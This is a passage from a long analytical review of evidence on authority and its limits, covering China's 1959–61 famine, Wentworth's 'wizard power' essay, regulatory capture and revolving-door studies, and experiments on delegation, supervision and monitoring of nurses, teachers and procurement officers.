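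A more serious limit of Martinez's evidence for the dictator's dilemma is that it shows the published figures are too high, but not that the ruler believes them. A government that inflates growth before an election may know the true number. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, allegedly admitted that the country's official output figures were unreliable, so at least some leaders in such systems distrust the figures they receive. These leaders can avoid believing a false number and still not know the true one.

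Poor performance under a powerful ruler can have causes other than poor information. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) find that autocracies built around one person do worse economically than other autocracies, and attribute this to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict.

### The Chinese famine of 1959–61

Few governments have had as much formal control over food as China's had in the late 1950s. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how the state banned private grain stores and markets, stopped peasants from moving, and fed them in communal kitchens. Each autumn it took grain from village depots to feed the cities, pay for imports and build up reserves. Between 16.5 million and 45 million people died in the three-year famine, most of them in the countryside.

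Grain production per head fell by about 15% in 1959, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China rapidly. The government blamed the weather. Later researchers also blame policies that took labour away from farming and weakened the incentive to work. But Meng and colleagues estimate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside as a whole still had enough to eat, with about 2,329 calories per person per day. Preventing mass death would have required 804, and supporting heavy labour and healthy children would have required 1,871.

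The famine therefore depended on how unevenly the food was spread. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in the provinces that produced more grain per head, which was not true in other years. Meng and colleagues explain this by the way the state set its quotas. It fixed them in advance, using past harvests, and took a larger share from more productive regions. Weak administration and political tension slowed communication, so the state could not easily change the quotas when the harvest disappointed. These invented figures show the effect:

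| Grain per person | Productive province | Poorer province |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest the planners expect | 400 kg | 250 kg |
| Quota fixed in advance | 200 kg | 50 kg |
| What they expect to leave | 200 kg | 200 kg |
| Actual harvest, a fifth smaller | 320 kg | 200 kg |
| What they actually leave | 120 kg | 150 kg |

The more productive province ends up hungrier even though officials follow the plan exactly. If the two provinces have equal populations, planners who knew the real harvests could take the same total and leave 135 kg per person in both.

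By a rough calculation, Meng and colleagues attribute 32–43% of the deaths to this mechanism. Officials exaggerated harvests at the time, so the three economists reconstructed production from weather, land and population instead of relying on official reports. To check the death figures, they also counted survivors by birth year in the 1990 census. Their main data cover 19 of the 24 provinces.

The state was slow to learn of the famine, or slow to act on it. Villages ran out of the 1959 harvest early in 1960, and death rates peaked by that spring, but the state began a systematic response only in the summer. In 1961 the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up thirty million tons of reserves, and China became a net importer of grain. Fear probably contributed to the delay. In the summer of 1959 Mao had dismissed the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising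 the Great Leap Forward, so a provincial leader who reported empty granaries that autumn took a considerable risk.

Ignorance is only part of the explanation. Meng and colleagues review other research which finds that the government favoured the cities and was determined to meet its export targets, and that provincial leaders took too much grain out of zeal or ambition. A government that exports grain despite knowing about hunger needs different aims rather than better reports.

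After the famine the state abandoned the most extreme policies and gradually reduced its share of the harvest, from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965. It otherwise left the procurement system much as it was, and no famine followed. Lower quotas gave the villages a margin, so a wrong forecast was less likely to kill people, even if the planners had not become better at forecasting.

### Kings and wizards

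China's planners lacked knowledge that villagers had. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is more concerned with knowledge that nobody has, or that a ruler cannot recognise in those who have it. *Orienting Toward Wizard Power* (Wentworth, 2025) contrasts the power of kings, which comes from commanding people and money, with the power of wizards, which comes from knowing how to make things. Wentworth calls king power mostly fake. In his account, leaders often resemble someone marching at the front of a parade that has its own route and stops following them if they leave it. They also cannot get what is not already for sale, because they do not know what to ask people to do.

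The parade argument resembles Dahl's example of the man on the street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right. It fits some leaders, but not a government that makes hundreds of millions of people eat in communal kitchens. The argument about knowledge is harder to dismiss. Wentworth illustrates it with smallpox in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020). Louis XV of France died of the disease in 1774, the same year that Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, protected his family by infecting them with cowpox, a milder disease. Wentworth adds that the king could have hired any number of healers who claimed to prevent smallpox, but had no way to tell which of them was right.

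Before Jesty tried his new method, doctors could already protect people against smallpox by inoculating them with material from a smallpox sore, which usually caused a mild case and lifelong immunity. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* puts the death rate from this procedure at about 0.33%, and at most 3%, compared with roughly 16% for natural smallpox. *The prevention and eradication of smallpox* quotes Voltaire, who had lived in London in the 1720s, on how the English used inoculation while the French dreaded it. Louis XV's successor had himself inoculated within weeks of the king's death. Money and power could secure protection once the French court believed in it. Wentworth's point about recognising the right expert therefore still holds, and Hayek attached the same difficulty to his concession about science.

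Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed in a reply to Wentworth that king power is often fake and that many people pursue it without checking whether it gets them what they wanted. But he thought it absurd to conclude that someone who wants a cure for ageing should personally learn all the relevant sciences. Wentworth answered that, for ageing at least, learning all the fields was the best approach. Shlegeris replied that most of the credit would probably go to specialists, and much of the rest to people who improved the overall strategy or decided who should work on what, which is work that relies on management.

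Other commenters gave examples from their own work. Wentworth had planned to make a more durable toothbrush, and an engineer who had spent two years designing one said factories would not attach bristles to fewer than about 100,000 brushes. The engineer's team glued bristles from shop-bought brushes onto its one working prototype, and the next step would have cost a couple of million dollars. A member of a team that took a vaccine to its first human trial at record speed said none of them had run such a trial before, and credited the way they worked together. Wentworth replied that groups often let each member pass the hard part to someone else.

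One commenter suggested that wizards create while kings mostly allocate, so adding wizards makes a society stronger but adding kings mainly increases competition for followers. The commenter acknowledged that a king can create power indirectly by building schools or redirecting wasted effort. This seems the fairest summary of the dispute. Specialists need someone to coordinate and pay them, so whoever does this has real power, but that power achieves little if the necessary knowledge does not exist or if its holder backs the wrong specialists.

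### Central programmes that worked

Smallpox also provides the best-known counterexample to a sweeping reading of Hayek and Scott. The World Health Organization (WHO) directed a worldwide vaccination campaign and declared the disease eradicated in 1980. China provides another counterexample, within one country. Infectious disease killed relatively few people during the famine, and the historians whom Meng and colleagues cite partly credit the same government's earlier public health measures. Scott himself accepted that a state's simplified facts let officials act early against epidemics.

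Vaccinating against smallpox and setting grain quotas required different kinds of knowledge. A smallpox vaccine works in much the same way in almost everyone, so an instruction written in Geneva is still correct in a village its author has never seen. Hayek had conceded that experts could have this kind of knowledge. The right grain quota, however, depended on that year's harvest in each district, so no general rule could determine it.

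The smallpox campaign was also better at getting bad news. Local officials sometimes hid outbreaks, but outbreaks were hard to hide because they spread and left survivors with scars. In several countries the campaign paid members of the public to report cases, so people gained from telling the truth. The campaign also tracked the number of cases, a measure very close to its goal of ending smallpox. Its leaders let field workers change the plan. When vaccine ran short in eastern Nigeria in 1966, staff vaccinated only around known cases and found that this stopped the outbreak. The campaign then used the method elsewhere.

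The same organisation's central direction did not succeed against malaria. In 1955 WHO began a worldwide eradication campaign that relied heavily on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. Spraying eliminated the disease in some countries, but elsewhere mosquitoes became resistant or rested outdoors, and local services could not keep up the work for long enough. In 1969 WHO gave up the goal of eradicating malaria worldwide within a set time and recommended that countries adapt their methods to local conditions.

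## Case studies and statistical tests of institutional capture

The World Health Organization openly gave up its malaria goal after years of evidence that the method was failing. The third condition, that holders keep both their position and their aims, can also fail without any announcement, when the same people stay in charge but their aims change.

### Leaders who depend on the organisation

Before the First World War, the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) was the largest socialist party in the world. It demanded equality and elected its leaders. The sociologist Robert Michels, an active member from 1902 to 1907, nevertheless concluded in *Political Parties* (1911) that a small group of officials ran it. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* quotes his summary: "Who says organization says oligarchy." The party was a hard test of this theory because its members believed in democracy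 more firmly than most.

Michels argued that a mass party needs people to edit its newspapers, manage its funds and plan its campaigns. These officials learn skills that ordinary members lack and control much of what members read about them, so they are hard to replace. Many SPD officials had been manual workers and would have had to return to worse-paid work if they lost office. They also had more to protect as the party grew, and good reason to put off a mass strike, which might have given the government an excuse to ban the party and seize its property. The entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* describes the leaders' interest as the survival and growth of the organisation itself. Michels thought socialists might win power without bringing about socialism.

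Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that large parties tend to fall under the control of professional officials. Michels went further and called his finding an iron law, which one case cannot establish. A single exception can refute such a law, and in 1956 Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described one in the American printers' union, where two internal parties competed and members regularly voted officers out.

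A few officials could also run a party for decades and still want a revolution, so rule by a few does not imply a change of aims. Michels sympathised with the revolutionary wing and counted caution as decline, but many members may have preferred higher wages to a revolution all along. Later readers saw confirmation of his argument in August 1914, when the SPD's deputies voted to fund the war despite the party's long opposition to militarism. Some deputies did fear for the organisation, but others feared a Russian invasion, so the vote fits more than one explanation.

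### Allies brought inside

Michels looked for the cause inside the organisation, but Philip Selznick, another sociologist, found one in the allies it needed. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) he studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US Congress had created in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. He interviewed its staff and read its files during the Second World War.

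The TVA's leaders said they worked through local institutions instead of imposing plans from Washington. In farming, this meant handing much of the programme to state agricultural colleges and their advisers, who had close ties to the Farm Bureau, an organisation of mostly better-off farmers. These allies had influence in Congress and helped defend the TVA, whose electricity business had powerful enemies among private utilities. In return, the TVA's farm staff sided with them against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers. The TVA also retreated from its policy of keeping a wide strip of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

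Selznick defined co-optation as bringing outsiders into an organisation's policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or existence. Sometimes the outsiders gain only a visible role and a share of the blame, but in the Tennessee Valley Authority's farm programme they gained real power over policy.

Selznick traced how particular decisions changed, which is good evidence that the mechanism operated. It is harder to tell whether the leaders were worse off as a result. The TVA became the largest electric utility in the United States, so a director who cared mainly about public power could have considered the bargain a success. Harcourt Morgan, one of the first three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee, itself an agricultural college, and may never have held the aims that the TVA supposedly abandoned. We also can't observe what would have happened if the TVA had refused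 the bargain, and it might have lost its funding.

*Power Plays*, a later historical study, re-examines Selznick's account and attributes the TVA's early development to policy networks, domination and conflicts within the New Deal. A single case can fit several theories, and more detail does not always show which is right.

### Suppliers of money, staff and information

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik generalised the point about allies in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Every organisation needs things it cannot produce itself, and whoever supplies them gains influence over it. That influence is greatest when the resource is essential, the supplier can freely decide who gets it, and there are few other suppliers. A health ministry that gets all its waiting-time figures from hospitals depends on them in this way, as does an AI company that relies on a few investors to pay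 for its computing power.

An organisation's conduct can change through the selection of its leaders, even if nobody's personal aims change. Leaders who refuse a supplier's demands may run out of money and lose their jobs, while more accommodating leaders keep theirs.

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, such as licensing rules that keep out competitors, and repay politicians with votes and money. Engstrom (2013) describes the classic account as one of asymmetric stakes, because the benefits are concentrated and the costs diffuse. Suppose a licensing rule costs ten million households £2 a year each and gives ten firms £2 million a year each. Few households will campaign over £2, but each firm could spend £1 million on lobbying and still profit. In Stigler's theory, the regulator may have served the industry from the beginning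 rather than abandoning better aims.

If the pressure comes with the office, it acts on whoever holds it. Suppose each year in office closes a fifth of the remaining gap between a minister's aims and those of the hospitals. After five years, about a third of the original gap remains (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A rival who had won instead would have drifted in the same way, so the two would now differ only a third as much as when they competed for the post. Capture can therefore make it matter less who wins, even when the winner began with much better aims than the rival.

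### Patent examiners and their future employers

Jobs are one thing outsiders can offer officials. If the prospect of a job influences officials, they should treat firms that might hire them more favorably. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, tested this at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave within a few years for law firms that file applications. After two years an examiner typically earns about $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn $160,000. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' decisions, but most do so with little checking.

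Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about a million patent decisions to the examiners' later careers. This let them compare how the same examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated the same firm. Examiners could not simply pick strong applications from firms they liked, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialised unit. Examiners granted patents to their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than to other firms. The average grant rate was 63%.

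An examiner might admire a firm and therefore both approve its applications and later join it, without any thought of a job at the time. Several further results make this less likely:

- Examiners were also more lenient to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, by about 5 percentage points in the most heavily controlled comparison. These were places where they probably looked for work.
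- The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private hiring and 7.4 in weak years.
- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old colleges, where they were more likely to end up working. Those who stayed at the patent office did not.

The favoured patents were also weaker. Later patents cited them 21–27% less often, and examiners had added fewer of the qualifying words that narrow a patent's scope. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an agreement. An examiner may simply avoid annoying people at a firm where they might soon apply for a job.

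This is strong evidence that job prospects changed decisions, but the effect on the office as a whole was small. Examiners who later joined law firms handled only 7% of the applications. Even if all of those had come from their future employers, granting them at a rate 11.9 points higher would have raised the overall grant rate by less than one percentage point.

### Securities lawyers who leave for private practice

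Someone who hopes to be hired for skill has a reason to be strict. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) looked for both effects at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. They traced 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, when data collection ended, 31% had moved to private law firms.

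Almost all such SEC cases end in a settlement, so winning is a poor measure of how hard the agency's lawyers tried. deHaan and colleagues instead measured the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who later joined private firms were no more lenient overall than their colleagues, and they collected more in the cases that brought damages.

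The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile on this measure, rather than a typical one, was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7% more likely. The results hardly changed when deHaan and colleagues controlled for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving, in case talented lawyers were both tougher and more likely to receive offers.

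They did find some signs of leniency, for instance among lawyers in Washington who went on to specialist firms. The data have a larger gap, however. The SEC does not publish the names of people it investigated and decided not to charge, so a lawyer who dropped a case as a favour to a future employer would not appear. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told The New York Times that current and former SEC employees had been in contact long before cases reached litigation.

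The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The patent study compares how an examiner treats a future employer with how the same examiner treats everyone else, while the SEC study mostly compares lawyers' average toughness. An official could work hard in general and still be lenient with one firm. The patent data suggest this may have happened. Excluding patents granted to future and prospective employers, patents granted by examiners who later left drew 6–9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues.

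### Staff who hold down their own pay

Both studies identify people by where they eventually went. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) observes officials while they are still in government. US law bars senior federal employees, for a year after they leave, from contacting their former agency on someone else's behalf. The ban applies once base salary reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021), so an employee who hopes to move to industry has a reason to stay just below it.

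Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined about 22 million yearly employment records from 2004 to 2021. In 33 of the 166 agencies they could test, unusually many salaries fell just below the threshold. They estimate that about half of the employees who would otherwise have earned just above it stayed below, giving up as much as $6,400 a year. When they repeated the test with a false threshold $20,000 lower, salaries clustered just below it in only two agencies.

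The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2014, and the cluster appeared there only after the exemption ended. Among SEC lawyers within $5,000 of the threshold, those above it then brought more enforcement actions relative to those below. That suggests the prospect of a private job had made them more lenient, contrary to the earlier SEC study. But the share of these lawyers below the threshold also rose from 64% to 94%, and the few who remained above it may have been unusually committed to public enforcement.

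More recent work is also divided. Miller and Curry (2026) find that federal prosecutors who leave for private practice are more lenient to corporate defendants than those who stay, most clearly in cases involving large law firms. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) finds that senior regulators who move between government and business enforce more strictly than their peers. The prospect of a private job can evidently make officials either stricter or more lenient. Most of these officials are also subordinates, so their leniency is partly an agency loss to whoever runs the regulator, and is weaker evidence about how the aims of ministers or founders change.

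### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, editors of the research collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think that observers diagnose capture far too readily. They trace the habit to some of the earliest evidence, an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because it would increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but it proves only that one interested observer expected capture.

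Their standard of proof has three parts. First, a researcher should state what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute. Second, they should show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. Third, they should provide evidence that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The patent study does well on the first two, since it shows that examiners granted weaker patents to particular firms. It has no evidence that the firms tried to get them, so strictly it shows biased decisions without proving capture. Selznick has evidence of pressure from the farm groups, but his account of what the TVA's purpose required is less certain.

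Some famous examples of capture fail the test for it. In 1927 the US radio regulator refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a re-examination found essentially no evidence that those stations had improperly influenced the decision. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported it. Moss and Carpenter also cite Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators of very complex industries must rely on companies for information. The resulting rules may favour the companies and still be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation.

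Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, which makes a regulation less useful, from strong capture, which makes it worse than having none. If a safety rule brings benefits worth 100 and costs 60, its net value is 40. Industry influence that reduces that value by 25 leaves a rule still worth 15. Influence that reduces it by 50 leaves a net loss of 10, and abolishing the rule would be better than keeping it as it is only in this second case. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare.

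That conclusion depends partly on how much weight to give the absence of proof. A demanding standard of proof protects agencies from false accusations, but it also misses influence that leaves no record, such as what James Kwak calls cultural capture. Regulators who spend years among industry experts may adopt the experts' views and sincerely believe that those views serve the public, without anyone having intended this. The same could happen to safety staff inside an AI company. According to an article in ProMarket, there is also no agreed way to measure capture and a shortage of qualified people who could do so without bias.

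### Where capture is likely and what limits it

Leniency is easiest when one person decides, few others check the decision, and the party that benefits has something valuable to offer. Patent examiners fit this description closely. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found more salaries clustered below the threshold at federal agencies that could issue rules without White House review or file lawsuits independently. Companies also spent more on lobbying these agencies, about $9.6 million a year on average, compared with $6.6 million for the rest. Independence may weaken supervision or make officials' experience more valuable to employers, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

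Whether holders of power get the results they want also depends on what they want. A minister who wants to give hospitals more money will meet little resistance from them, but one who wants to close the worst hospitals has to get staff and information from people with good reason to object.

The most direct statistical evidence concerns bans on contacting a former agency, and it is mixed. The rise in enforcement among SEC lawyers above the salary threshold suggests that such a ban can work, but the clusters of salaries below it show that people can easily avoid a ban that depends on pay. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that congressional staff also kept their pay below the threshold of a similar rule. In a model fitted to the federal data, doubling the ban to two years reduces leniency by only 0.5%, and abolishing it increases leniency by 1.7%. Tying the ban to an official's duties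 instead of salary would make it harder to avoid, though it might deter more recruits.

Officials also bring loyalties from earlier jobs. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research suggesting that SEC staff who came from industry identify less with their old professions after several years of service. Restrictions lasting a year or two may therefore end too early. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers.

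Moss and Carpenter list many other defences, including court review, public comment on draft rules, independent experts and staff whose job is to argue the opposite case. They believe such defences already keep the worst capture in check, but say research on prevention is at an early stage. Outside review also depends on reviewers having the time and a reason to look closely. Patent supervisors had to approve every decision by a junior examiner, but they had their own cases to finish and were rewarded for their units' output.

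## Experiments on authority, in the laboratory and in public services

Researchers who study capture have to compare officials who chose their own careers. An experimenter can instead decide at random who holds authority, faces supervision or can earn a bonus, so that differences between the groups come from the assignment rather than from the people in them. Laboratory games show how people use authority and respond to it when very little else affects their choices. Trials in schools, clinics and factories show what happens to instructions in working organisations.

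### Keeping authority at a loss

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority into a card game, played mostly by students in Zurich. A principal and an agent are shown 36 cards. One is face up and pays each of them 10 points. The other 35 are face down: one is the principal's favourite, one is the agent's favourite, and 33 pay nothing. Each player can buy a chance of seeing all the cards, and the price rises steeply, from 6.25 points for a 50% chance to 25 points for certainty. The player with the decision right picks a card after receiving a recommendation from the other. The principal starts with this right and can give it to the agent before either player buys a chance to see the cards.

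In the version where delegation paid best, the principal's favourite card was worth 40 points to the principal and 20 to the agent, while the agent's favourite was worth 35 to the principal and 40 to the agent. If both players simply maximise their expected earnings, a principal who keeps authority buys a 45% chance of seeing the cards and the agent buys a 35% chance. The principal can then expect

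10 + 0.45 × 30 + 0.55 × 0.35 × 25 − 5.06 ≈ 23.3 points.

The 30 and 25 are what the two favourite cards add to the sure 10 points, and 5.06 is the cost of searching. If the principal gives authority away, the agent has more reason to search and buys a 55% chance, so the principal can cut back to 25%. The principal's expected earnings rise to

10 + 0.55 × 25 + 0.45 × 0.25 × 30 − 1.56 ≈ 25.6 points.

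The agent also gains, so every principal in this version should delegate. But principals delegated in only 42.7% of rounds, and 40% of them never delegated. They earned an average of 26.6 points in rounds when they delegated and 18.4 when they did not. In a version with a smaller predicted gain, they delegated 35.5% of the time. They did respond to the incentives, delegating only about 15% of the time in the two versions where keeping authority was the better choice.

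The principals who delegated may have differed from the others, so the gap in earnings does not prove that the others made a costly choice. Fehr and colleagues therefore asked the principals how hard they expected the agent to search. By those expectations, principals gave up money in 92% of their decisions to keep authority in the most favourable version. The figure was still 75% under the pessimistic assumption that the principal would stop searching altogether after delegating. Practice helped only a little. In a 50-round version with a larger gain from delegation, the rate of delegation rose at first and then levelled off, averaging 56.5% over the last 25 rounds.

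A dislike of being overruled seems to explain much of this reluctance. A principal who delegates and then sees the cards may have to watch the agent pick the wrong one. Principals who had just experienced this were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had earned the same amount without seeing the cards. Fehr and colleagues also ran a version in which the subordinate could not search, so the agent never overruled a principal who knew the best card. Principals delegated 67.1% of the time in that version, compared with 41.3% in a similar version where they could be overruled, even though delegation paid better in the latter.

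Authority also changed how hard people worked. Players with the decision right searched more than was profitable, given what they expected from the other player. Subordinates, who lacked this right, chose not to search at all in 28.5% to 54% of cases, depending on the version and the role, although a 5% chance of seeing the cards cost only 0.06 points. A holder who insists on deciding can therefore lose more of the subordinates' effort than incentive theory predicts.

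People might keep authority at a loss because they dislike risk, or because they enjoy deciding. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed a way to separate these motives. Each principal first stated the lowest effort from the agent that would make it worth handing over the decision. At that level of effort, the principal should have been indifferent between deciding and delegating. Each principal later put a cash value on two lotteries with the same odds and payoffs as those two options but no decision right. If principals cared only about money and risk, they would have valued the lotteries equally. They valued the one that matched delegation about 17% more on average, so they had demanded that much extra before giving up the decision.

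A large majority of subjects demanded such a premium. Ferreira reports in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* that subjects in France and Japan also valued control for its own sake. Those experiments tested three possible motives: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect, which is more consistent with wanting to depend on one's own efforts than with enjoying command over other people.

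Paying for the right to decide is not necessarily a mistake, because people may value the right itself. But their willingness to pay does mean that people will compete for positions, and refuse to give them up, even when the position does little to produce the result they say they want.

### Supervision that lowers effort

A principal who keeps the right to decide may still worry that subordinates do too little, but imposing a minimum standard can make them do even less. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this in a game where an agent with 120 points chose how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the agent free. A purely selfish agent who is free gives nothing, so in theory the minimum can only help. When the minimum was 10 points, however, agents gave an average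 of 17.5 points if the principal imposed it and 23 if the principal left them free. Most principals left the agents free, and they earned more than those who imposed the minimum.

A minimum raises the contribution of selfish agents but can discourage generous ones, so its total effect depends on the mix of agents and on how much the generous ones cut back. Suppose that, without a minimum, half of the agents would give 0 and the other half 40, and that a minimum of 10 makes the selfish half give 10. If the generous half then give only 20, the average falls from 20 to 15. If they give 32, it rises to 21. Agents can resent the rule in both cases, but the principal loses by imposing it only in the first.

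In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 subjects, using the two lower minimums from the original. Some agents again gave less when the principal controlled them, but the reduction was usually too small to make control backfire. The hidden cost can also vanish when the minimum binds both sides. A ministry that sets minimum standards should therefore expect to lose some goodwill, but it has little reason to expect total effort to fall. Players in these games meet once and have no job to lose, whereas an employee who resents a rule usually has to keep working under it.

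### Power and the illusion of control

People who overestimate what their power can achieve may give ambitious orders without checking whether they will work. *Illusory Control* (2009), by Nathanael Fast and three other psychologists, tested whether power leads people to overestimate their control. In the first experiment, some of the 38 participants recalled having power over someone, some recalled someone having power over them, and the rest did neither. Each could then win $5 by predicting the roll of a die, and chose whether to roll it themselves or let the experimenter do it. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll, compared with 58% of those who had recalled lacking it and 69% of the rest. Another experiment assigned people the role of manager or subordinate, and the managers believed they had more control than the subordinates did over things their role could not affect.

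The study had only 38 participants, and someone may want to roll a die because it is fun. Later work also casts doubt on the recall method. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* describes a conceptual replication of work by Fast and colleagues with online workers. Recalling an experience of power was a relatively weak way to make them feel powerful, and did not improve their mood as expected. The psychologist Lammers and several co-authors defend the method. They find that its effect depends on how easily people can recall such an experience, which could explain why some replications fail. Replications across the social and behavioural sciences have confirmed only about half of the claims they retested, so a striking result from such a small sample would deserve caution even without these doubts.

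There is better evidence against a related belief, that merely choosing makes people feel more likely to win. Psychologists had accepted this belief since a 1975 study in which people who chose their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) tested it in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Across lotteries with known and unknown odds, people who chose rarely felt more likely to win than people who were given a number. In one experiment, people bet part of a 50-cent bonus on a number from 1 to 6 that either they or the computer had picked, and both groups bet an average of 21 cents.

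Where a difference did appear, Klusowski and colleagues traced it to beliefs that people already held. Suppose 30% of people think the middle one of three identical tickets is lucky. If everyone chooses a ticket, that 30% take the middle one and feel confident. If a computer assigns the tickets, only a third of these believers get the middle one, so 10% of the whole group feel confident. Choice then appears to create an illusion of control, although it has changed nobody's beliefs.

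These experiments varied choice, not power, so they do not refute Fast and colleagues. But they show how easily researchers can mistake an existing belief for an effect of being in charge. The same problem arises with real leaders, who may be overconfident because overconfident people seek office.

### Monitoring nurses in Rajasthan

Laboratory games cannot show whether a district official will pass on an order. In Udaipur district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, government nurses were supposed to staff small village health centres, but a survey had found these closed more than half the time. The district administration asked a local non-governmental organisation (NGO), Seva Mandir, to monitor the nurses. Nurses in the monitored centres had to stamp the date and time on a register several times a day, using a tamper-proof machine. The administration announced that it would cut the pay of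 nurses who missed more than half of the monitored days and suspend those who continued to stay away.

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) compared these centres with others chosen at random to continue as before. After about six months, monitored nurses were present roughly 60% of the time, about twice the rate at the other centres. But the local health administration could excuse nurses from attending, for example because of a meeting or a survey, and it did so more and more often. Nurses also reported more broken machines. Eighteen months after the scheme began, monitored nurses came to work no more often than the rest.

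The early success rules out the explanation that this failure occurred because nurses do not respond to money. The penalty was still formally in place, and the NGO still collected the records, but fewer absences counted toward the penalty. Anyone who looked only at unexcused absences would have thought the scheme was still working.

The same NGO, Seva Mandir, had more lasting success with its own employees. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, studied its one-teacher schools in the same region. In 57 schools chosen at random, a pupil photographed the teacher at the start and end of each day with a camera that recorded the date and time, and the teacher's pay depended on the number of valid days. Teachers in these schools were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% in the other schools, and the improvement lasted more than two years. Their pupils also scored higher on tests.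 Seva Mandir employed the teachers and calculated their pay itself, so no separate administration could excuse their absences. The comparison between nurses and teachers is informal, since the jobs and pay schemes differed in other ways.

### Contract teachers in Kenya

Kenya's government planned to hire 18,000 teachers on fixed-term contracts, partly because earlier trials by NGOs had found that such teachers raised pupils' test scores. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment within this reform that compared two organisations offering the same job. Of 192 schools selected across the country, a third received money for a contract teacher through the NGO World Vision, a third through the education ministry, and a third received nothing.

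Teachers hired through World Vision raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. Those hired through the ministry had no measurable effect. The two groups had similar qualifications and identical contracts, so neither factor could explain much of the difference.

Bold and colleagues found that the ministry paid its teachers later and inspected their schools less often. The national teachers' union campaigned against the contracts and sued the government, which eventually promised to move contract teachers into permanent posts. Teachers who expected a permanent job had much less reason to fear losing a temporary one, even though their contract had the same terms as their colleagues'.

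The union made the incentive ineffective without disobeying anyone, by changing what teachers expected the government to do later. An NGO running a small trial faced no such opposition because it could not threaten the terms of teachers' employment nationwide. The earlier trials therefore gave a good estimate of what contract teachers could do, but not of what the ministry would get by ordering their use.

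### Autonomy for government buyers in Punjab

The Rajasthan results could suggest giving mid-level officials less discretion. In Pakistan's Punjab province, shifting authority from the people who checked purchases to officials further down the hierarchy did help. Procurement officers in government offices there buy everyday goods such as paper and printer toner. State accountants have to approve the purchases, and can ask for more documents or delay payment. They are supposed to prevent waste and corruption, but suppliers who expect to wait months for their money may charge more.

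Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, ran an experiment with 600 of these officers in 26 districts. One group received more autonomy. They could spend more cash without prior approval, and the accountants had to work from a fixed list of documents. A second group could earn a bonus for buying at good prices, a third received both the autonomy and the bonus, and a fourth received neither. The experimenters collected detailed descriptions of each item so that they could compare the prices of pens or reams of paper of similar quality.

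Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9% without lowering quality, while bonuses alone had little effect on average. Both effects depended on how quickly accountants approved purchases. Where accountants tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, autonomy saved money but bonuses did not, because officers who wanted a better price could do little about the delay. Where accountants approved purchases promptly, bonuses reduced prices and autonomy made little difference.

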